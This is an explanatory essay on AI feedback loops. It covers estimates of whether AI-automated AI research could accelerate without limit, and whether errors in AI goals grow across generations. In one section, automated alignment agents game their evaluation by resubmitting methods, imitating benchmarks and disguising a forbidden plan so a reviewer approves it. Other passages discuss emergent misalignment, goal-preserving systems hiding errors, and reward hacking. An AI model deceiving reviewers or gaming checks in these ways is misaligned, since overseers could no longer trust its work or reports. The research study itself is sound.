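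How short the generation time could get depends on the loop. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months for a better way of training a model, to seconds for a better version of the software wrapped around it. He thinks the very short loops would quickly run out of improvements if the slower parts stayed the same. In the sequence he finds most plausible, growth starts at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, continues exponentially at machine speed, and finally levels off.

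**Tasks AI cannot do.** *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work it does per unit of computing on those tasks. Running more copies of a system does not help with a task that none of them can do. Simple models treat the two quantities as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible.

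Aghion and colleagues modeled research that needs every task, so its output depends on the scarcest input, which would be human researchers. If ideas keep getting harder to find, automating a fixed set of tasks raises the level of research once, without changing its long-run growth rate. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is permanently faster, because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. This gradual automation adds to n in the notation used here.

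Cunningham and colleagues describe a related case that they call a growth spurt. Suppose the computation needed to train a model has two parts, and AI can reduce only one of them. Progress is rapid while the reducible part is large. Once that part has almost disappeared, the other makes up nearly all the computation, and further reductions barely matter. They also distinguish the narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy needs, and the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones.

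Some improvements have an obvious ceiling. For example, code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double that figure. Aghion and colleagues contrast computing speed, which has risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War, with the efficiency of power stations, which has improved modestly and is limited by thermodynamics. Near a ceiling, each doubling takes more research than the last, so r falls, and f falls with it. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips and of neural networks and the information in the available training data. Any of these may be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

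The outcome depends mostly on the limits once f is near or above 1. The table continues the earlier example and gives the years needed to reach a ceiling on software efficiency. It ignores all other limits.

| Loop share s | Feedback factor f | Years to a ceiling 100 times today's efficiency | Years to a ceiling 1 million times today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 16.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
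| 0.8 | 0.96 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

If f rises from 0.96 to 1.08, past the threshold of 1, efficiency reaches the lower ceiling about three months sooner and the higher one less than a year sooner. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1 million makes the final efficiency ten thousand times higher. Zaliapin and Ghil showed that the climate equation has the same weakness near f = 1, but climate models give at least a rough range for the bend in the curve that determines the warming there. There is no comparable estimate of the ceiling on software efficiency, and knowing f precisely would not provide one.

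Growth can also be dangerous without running away. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times as fast but then speeds it up no further. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress, with no explosion in the mathematical sense.

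## How strong the AI research loop is: estimates from 2024 to 2026

The loop runs away if f, the product of the returns to research r and the loop share s, stays above 1. Economists can estimate r from records of past research, but they have almost no record for s because AI systems did little useful research before 2025. Most of the public figures for s come from the companies that build the systems.

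### Returns to research

Computer chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, test changes that volunteers propose, and the records are public. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, uses the number of tests as the research input. It converts each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error follows a bell curve, r has about a 13 percent chance of exceeding 1.

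They also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem solver. For these they had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured research input by the number of authors publishing in each field. All four median estimates were above 1, but each was based on a single data point, and none of the differences from 1 was statistically significant. Epoch AI put more weight on chess.

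*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the paper behind the post, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, describes a problem that more data may not solve. Research input and efficiency usually grow together, and when they do, statistics cannot separate their effects. In the United States, productivity and the number of researchers had a correlation of 0.974 between 1948 and 2014, so 67 yearly figures provide about as much information as three. Such data can give the ratio r = a/b, which was about 0.25 for the whole economy, but not a or b separately. Even the ratio is hard to estimate, because its denominator is uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that the standard error of r should strictly be infinite unless they excluded unrealistic values of a. Climate sensitivity also has a long tail because of an uncertain denominator.

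*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the main estimates for AI. Ho and Whitfill counted papers in three fields, and their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Each is at least three times as wide as the interval for f that Roe and Baker used for the climate, and only the language model interval is entirely above 1.

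Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision research that produced residual connections, which language models use. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff and computing budget from late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing 3.7-fold and software efficiency threefold. With a weight of two-thirds on computing, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, which puts r at 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

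How output is measured matters as much. OpenAI once estimated that the computing needed to reach a set score in image recognition halved every 16 months, while Epoch's method gave nine months. For the same growth in research, using OpenAI's figure instead of Epoch's would lower an r of 1.4 to 0.8.

Alan Chan, of the research institute GovAI, wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. They explain why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly while researchers were collecting the data, so estimates may be too high because they credit software with gains that came from bigger computers. But most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Modellers allow for these errors by using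 very wide ranges. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from an r of 1.25, with about a factor of ten of uncertainty in the exponent in r's denominator.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

All these estimates are relevant to a runaway only if AI can supply everything that research needs. AI might take over the researchers' work while the laboratories remain unable to run more experiments. If computing has a weight of two-thirds in research, doubling labour alone adds a third as much as doubling everything, so s is one-third even at full automation. Ho and Whitfill make this correction, which lowers all their estimates of f below 1, to about 0.4 to 0.6 from the paper counts and about 0.3 from the OpenAI figures.

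However, s returns to 1 if doubling efficiency also doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run. That holds only if useful experiments stay the same size. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones, and the largest models keep growing, they gain much less.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used two models to estimate how easily the companies could replace computing with researchers. When they counted all research computing alike, the two inputs looked like substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. When they adjusted for the size of the largest models, the inputs looked like complements, and neither was much use without the other. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote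 the September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive.

Even if the inputs are complements, the limit may be a long way off. Economists often write the pace of research as

(½K^q + ½L^q)^(1/q)

where K is computing for experiments and L is research labour, each as a multiple of today's amount. If q is below zero, more labour eventually stops helping, and unlimited labour raises the pace to 2^(−1/q) times today's. At q = −0.2 the limit is 32, which agrees with the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) At q = −0.4 the limit is less than 6, and at q = −0.1 it is about 1,000. Epoch's researchers, whom Forethought quotes, say that nobody has a good estimate of this number.

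Cunningham and colleagues discuss another way software may depend on hardware. They cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some new methods may work well only on bigger computers, so progress could stall if computing stopped growing. But the historical data also fit another explanation, that researchers developed such methods because they expected bigger computers and might have found different ones without them.

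Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers systems that can automate all of AI research. If computing power did not limit these systems, r would determine the outcome. Eth and Davidson think r could be above 1, though the evidence is mixed. The figures above support a value below 1 almost as well as one above 1.

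### How much AI adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to measure the loop's current strength. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research input had each been roughly tripling every year. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimated that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, which is about 15 percent more effort for each point.

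The actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so s is about 0.56. With r at 1, f is also 0.56 and the gain is 2.3.

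The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers in early 2026, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The growth rate of software efficiency is at least as uncertain. The table repeats the calculation with the published rates that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their other figures.

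| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | f if AI doubled research effort | f if AI quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, initial training only) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models, initial training only) | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (initial training only) | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.14 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (all software) | 2.10 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

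The published figures are therefore consistent with anything from a negligible loop to one already above the threshold. It may be wrong to combine the tenfold rate with threefold growth in research input, since faster progress could come from faster-growing input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is growing much faster than threefold, r is lower than that combination implies.

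The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, whereas the loop's current strength depends on the effect of the next point. If engineers had gained the whole fourfold increase in the last nine points, the loop would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. METR (2026), where two of the authors work, calls the calibration "very loose" in a note on the paper.

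Spending gives a second way to estimate s. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI reflects how much AI contributes at the margin. Cunningham and colleagues put s at that share multiplied by a number between about 1 and 2, which reflects how much a better system is worth compared with more copies of a weaker one. If r is 1, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI before the loop could sustain itself.

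No company publishes that share, but it can be roughly estimated from an OpenAI chart. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the chart shows the median researcher using about $150 of AI a day in June 2026 and about $600 by late August. Suppose each researcher costs $1,200 a day and their experiments cost another $2,400. AI then accounts for 4 percent of research spending in June and 14 percent in August, and f rises from 0.04–0.08 to 0.14–0.28. OpenAI's researchers probably cost more than that, which would lower these estimates. The trend matters more than the level, since s would have more than tripled in about two months. Willison's best guess is that AI use rose because the researchers had gained access to a stronger model.

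Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These figures are part of Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Anthropic reported them itself and used its own models to make the ratings. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in a comparison of research decisions.

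None of these measures is s. More code does not necessarily mean more research progress, and a quarter of the work may be the easiest quarter. Anthropic also reported that the pace of its progress had not doubled for a sustained period. If research effort had quadrupled, progress should be about 2.3 times as fast, with a = 0.6 as in the earlier examples. Either effort has grown by less than the staff think, or extra effort speeds up progress less than the equation assumes.

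The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. In the notation used here, that puts f between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the August estimate based on OpenAI's spending.

Controlled trials don't rely on self-reports. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use AI on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Later systems are much better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is a reason to distrust the surveys.

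METR ran another test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1 percent gain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version. The agents found some gains cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, much sooner than people's did.

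Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. A new system will look very productive at first because nobody has used it on the easy problems yet. A measurement of s from its first months would be too high for later months, unless a better system that can solve harder problems has arrived by then. The test used a small model and the main curve came from a single run, so it is better evidence for the pattern than for the size of the effect.

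### How forecasts inherit the uncertainty

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, and assumed that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

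The answer depends heavily on r. The table uses the same starting pace and the same b, and treats growth as continuous, which shortens the central case from 17 to 15 months.

| r | Time until progress is 10 times as fast | Gain in software efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 6 months | 13-fold |
| 1.39 | 15 months | 370-fold |
| 1.2 | 2.4 years | 90,000-fold |
| 1.1 | 4.8 years | 8 billion-fold |
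| 1.0 or less | never | not applicable |

The interval for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09, includes the value of r in every row of the table. When r is close to 1, the total improvement available also matters. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could improve by between 6 and 16 powers of ten before reaching its limits. With r at 1.1, a tenfold acceleration needs about 10 powers of ten of improvement, so software might reach its limits first even though r is above 1.

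The timing also depends on the individual values of a and b, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found hard to separate. If both were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the wait would double to 30 months.

The size of the initial boost from automation is uncertain as well. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. In Forethought's model, the first systems that can automate all the research speed up progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The model draws thousands of random combinations of these values, which shows the range of results but cannot narrow it.

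Forecasts of when AI will be able to do the research have a similar weakness. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors describe AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass people within a few years. Josephson (2025) notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that this may depend on a software intelligence explosion.

One of the scenario's supporting models extrapolated METR's time horizon. This is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, as efficiency does in the research loop when f is above 1.

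Chan and colleagues estimate the recent doubling time at about three months. The table starts with tasks that take a person one working day and shows what happens if that doubling time stays constant or changes with each doubling.

| Change in each doubling time | Tasks of one working year | Tasks of 250 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 34 months | 108 months | never |
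| None | 24 months | 48 months | never |
| 5% shorter | 20 months | 34 months | 60 months |
| 10% shorter | 17 months | 24 months | 30 months |

A year of data could hardly distinguish these rows. Four doublings take 12 months at a constant rate and just over 10 months if each is 10 percent shorter than the one before, and errors in measuring the horizon could easily hide that difference. Yet the later dates differ by years between rows.

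In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. One of the main objections was that the accelerating curve had little support in the data and largely determined the result. The date when the curve reaches an infinite horizon does not depend on the present horizon. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, a system that can do one-day tasks and one that can do only one-second tasks both reach an infinite horizon in 30 months.

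Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. He defended the upward bend, because a system that can do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite horizon, so a trend leading to such a system has to bend upward eventually. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will accelerate at some point, but it does not show that the acceleration has started or how fast it is. The group's later AI Futures Model still has to assume a value for how much harder or easier each doubling becomes.

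Expert opinion does not settle the matter, partly because people answer different questions. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast concerns s, so it could come true even if r stayed below 1.

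### Whether the evidence can be combined

The climate sensitivity range narrowed in 2020 because three largely independent lines of evidence constrained the same quantity, the feedback parameter λ. AI has four candidate lines of evidence (research economics, laboratory data, controlled productivity trials, and benchmark trends), but they mostly measure different things. Research economics provides estimates of r, while laboratory data and controlled trials bear on s, so combining them compounds the errors instead of reducing them.

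The overall pace of progress is the closest thing to direct evidence on f, much like the record of warming since the nineteenth century. But companies have been adding staff and chips while AI has been helping with research, so a faster pace could come from either. Nobody outside the companies knows how fast staff and chips have grown, and this uncertainty complicates estimates of f much as uncertainty about aerosol cooling complicates estimates from the warming record.

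The estimates also share sources. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r and Cunningham and colleagues' calibration both use Epoch's work on software efficiency, and the calibration also uses Epoch's benchmark index. Chan and colleagues take r from Ho and Whitfill and base their statement that the loop is approaching the threshold on Cunningham and colleagues. Parker Whitfill co-wrote three of the main papers. These overlaps do not make the results wrong, but the papers are not independent of one another.

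If rising computing power drove much of what researchers count as software progress, r is too high in every estimate that uses those data, and this error could affect nearly all the evidence. Benchmark gains could overstate the growth in AI's contribution to research, because systems can do well on benchmarks without being equally useful in practice. Controlled trials have neither problem and are the most independent of the four lines of evidence, but there are few of them and they test small tasks.

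Sherwood and colleagues could also treat λ as roughly fixed while they gathered evidence. Neither r nor s is as stable. The simplest way to measure r is to divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research input. This assumes steady growth, which Cunningham and colleagues do not expect to last if the loop becomes strong. Most data on r come from a time when people did the research and computing grew quickly. The OpenAI spending figures suggest that s changed a lot within a single summer.

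An ice age gives climate scientists a large and fairly well-known forcing. The AI equivalent would be a large, known change in what AI can contribute to AI research, followed by a measurement of how much faster the next generation improved, with everything else held constant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that existing evaluations measure parts of the loop but do not identify how a better AI researcher affects the productivity of later AI development.

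Experiments could give better estimates. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers random computing budgets and comparing how much each group achieves. They also want to test whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, running the same experiment with AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

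These experiments would show how far computing limits s, which the existing data do not show. They would still not cover a full turn of the loop, and only a few companies could run a test at the scale of the largest models, because it needs as much computing as training one. The same companies hold the other missing figures, such as how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report these numbers.

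## Whether errors in an AI system's goals amplify

The research loop affects how capable AI systems become, but not what they try to do. Training never gives a system exactly the goals its developers intended, and a small error might become a large one in several ways. Systems that help train their successors might pass their errors on. Training on one narrow task might change a system's behaviour everywhere else. A system might also become so good at pursuing a slightly wrong target that it does harm a weaker system could not. Only the first of these is a feedback loop, so the gain formula applies directly only to that one.

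### Errors passed to successors

Suppose a system's goals differ from the intended ones by an amount e. The system helps to train a successor, which inherits a share k of that error, called the carry-over factor here, and picks up a new error d of its own. The successor's error is

e' = k × e + d

If k is below 1, the error levels off once each generation loses as much old error as it gains new error. Setting e' equal to e gives

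e = d / (1 − k)

This is the gain formula with k in place of f. At k = 0.9 the error settles at ten times what one round of training adds, and at k = 1 or above it never settles. The table gives the error in units of d for a system that starts with no error.

| Carry-over factor k | After 3 generations | After 10 | After 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
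| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 50 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 16 | 1,164 | no limit |

Over the first ten generations, the total error changes gradually as k passes 1. After ten generations it is 6.5 when k is just below 1 and 16 when k is just above it, and the difference becomes dramatic only after dozens of generations. The number of generations depends partly on the capability loop, because AI that speeds up research also allows more generations per year.

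The table assumes that every new error points the same way. If the errors are independent and as likely to cancel as to reinforce one another, the typical error settles at d/√(1 − k²), which at k = 0.9 is 2.3 times d instead of ten times. A shared cause, such as every generation learning from the same flawed method of rating answers, would bring back the larger figure.

### The case for a carry-over factor below 1

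The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that corrigible systems, which help their overseers find and fix mistakes instead of resisting correction, would correct inherited errors. As quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he first observed that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. If it has inherited a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will persist, or drift further if later agents also pass on their values badly. In the notation used here, k is 1 and each generation adds d.

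A corrigible agent would instead prefer to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even where its own are slightly wrong. Each generation's preferences would then be closer to the overseer's, which puts k below 1. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction", because systems that start out roughly right would move towards the correct goals.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes the image of a basin, treating it as an abstract description of how engineers improve a design by testing it, finding a problem, working out the cause and fixing it. Corrigibility matters because a system without it generally has incentives to interfere with this process. On this account, the engineers improve the system's goals, and the system only has to let them. If that is right, k depends on how many faults the tests reveal and how well the engineers understand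 them.

Tests may reveal little about corrigibility, because it depends on a system's motives, which nobody can measure. A very persuasive system might also win its overseers' approval for almost anything, so their approval would no longer show that its goals were right. A system that acted to preserve its goals would be worse still, because it would pass its errors on in full and hide them from the tests.

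The basin may therefore have an edge if k rises with the error, which could happen because a badly flawed system corrects less and hides more. For example, if k = 0.5 + 0.1e, where e is the error, and each generation adds 0.4 of new error, an error that starts below 4 settles at 1, while one that starts above 4 grows without limit. If the new error per generation exceeds 0.625, no level is stable and the basin disappears. Bloch-Johnson and colleagues described a similar loss of balance in a climate whose feedbacks strengthen with warming. Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect a basin, but it does not establish how wide the basin is or whether current systems are inside it.

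### Inherited traits and automated repairs

One AI system can influence another through data that look harmless. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's. The researchers also found that misalignment, meaning harmful or malicious behaviour that developers did not intend, could spread from model to model.

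The effect looks fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced it to LoRA, a way to further train a finished model that uses less computing power. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. They trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, compared with 9 percent before training. The figure fell to 13 percent when they removed the standing instruction that had accompanied the training data. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and vanished when they trained the whole model.

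Given these results, subliminal learning is an unreliable way for errors to pass between generations, at least in open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation on those models.

The best evidence that AI can repair errors comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on a small open model. It then saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried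 again. A monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues had 28 experienced researchers propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

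A smaller experiment came closer to the case where one model helps train its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model to 65 percent on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after its full training. For these ten failures, a weaker system helped correct a stronger one, which is what a k below 1 requires. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

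Untested failures may matter more over many generations. Suppose tests cover 80 percent of the new error in each generation, and training removes half of all the error they cover. The covered error settles at 1.6 times d. The uncovered error carries over in full, so it reaches the same size after eight generations and keeps growing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models to justify one.

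Fixing one failure can also worsen another, which is why Sonnet 5 had to treat all ten together. Suppose each of two failures carries over 60 percent of its own error, and repairing it adds half of its error to the other. Each failure would shrink by 40 percent per generation on its own, but together they grow by 10 percent. Whether errors keep growing depends on the combined strength of the feedbacks across the whole system, as in the economic networks that Davidson, Korinek and co-authors modelled.

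The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In other runs they built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not apply to a system that is.

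### From narrow training to broad misconduct

Errors can also spread within a single system. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, and some of its answers encouraged violence or argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the team picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

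Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment and proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. The wrong advice caused broad misalignment in every field, and more of it than insecure code did. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models.

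Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, including the rest of its behaviour. Later work on open models supports this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in well-behaved models by strengthening single features. They could also return misaligned models to near their original misalignment rates. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

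When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, misalignment appeared only once bad examples made up 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code. Below those levels, the standard test detected no misalignment, although the toxic persona was already more active at 5 percent. A model might therefore pass the test even though it has already started to change.

Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it in GPT-4o but in only 2 of 12 open models. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, and counted the model as misaligned only if the insecure version was significantly worse. The two models that showed the effect in both training runs each had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and Schreiber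 and Goldstein concluded that larger models are more susceptible.

That conclusion has not held up well. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. The misaligned share of its answers to unrelated questions was 27, 35 and 27 percent, respectively. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between model size and misalignment. The type of training data probably explains much of the conflict, since bad advice also had a stronger effect than bad code in OpenAI's experiments.

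Domingues and colleagues measured how far each model moved from its original behaviour towards the worst possible score, averaged over eight kinds of misconduct. The same 13 datasets moved one model by 0.57 and another by 0.08. A third barely moved, possibly because LoRA could alter only part of its unusual design. Developers who knew exactly what was in the data would still have struggled to predict the outcome. But this process has no feedback loop, so there is no gain to calculate. The uncertainty comes from not knowing how a model generalises, and experiments can reduce that uncertainty.

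The misalignment was often easy to undo. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it in their insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the problem by stopping training early. When misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it.

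Some repairs hide a fault instead of removing it. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that three mitigations used in production reduced misalignment but left some that still appeared when triggered, even by entirely harmless prompts. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models adversarial prompts, one model behaved much like its fully trained version. A successor trained on such a model's output could inherit a fault that the tests had missed.

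### Optimising an imperfect target

A target can be only slightly wrong and still cause trouble if a system pursues it hard enough. Companies train chat models partly with a reward model, a program that has learned from people's ratings to score answers. Its score can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error. As training raises U, some of the increase comes from V and some from X. (Goodhart's law describes the general problem: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.)

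To limit the damage, developers usually penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new model often gives answers that the old one would rarely have given. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail if the error X is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail falls more slowly than an exponential, as fat tails do.

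A worked example shows why. Suppose the old model gives an answer scoring above some high value t with a tiny probability q, and training raises that probability to 10/t. The average score rises by about 10, whatever t is. The KL cost is approximately

(10/t) × ln[(10/t)/q]

If the tail is fat, with q = 1/t², the penalty is 0.09 at t = 1,000 and 0.001 at t = 100,000. If the tail is exponential, with q = e^(−t), the penalty stays near 10 at both values. With a fat tail, a model can therefore earn a high average score with almost no penalty by giving an extremely high-scoring answer on rare occasions and otherwise behaving as before. The true quality of its answers hardly changes.

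Choosing answers by their score can also amplify errors. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's true quality, V, and an error, X. If V and X follow independent bell curves of equal width, about half of any high score reflects real quality, and stricter selection keeps improving the answers. If X has a fat tail and V does not, a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error. With strict enough selection, the average quality of the chosen answers then falls back to that of an answer picked at random.

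Kwa and colleagues checked whether real reward models have such tails. In one test, an open reward model's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found 1 percent of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence, because the string was so improbable, and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests light tails, although the scores combine quality with error and are only indirect evidence about the error. The experiments covered small, early reward models.

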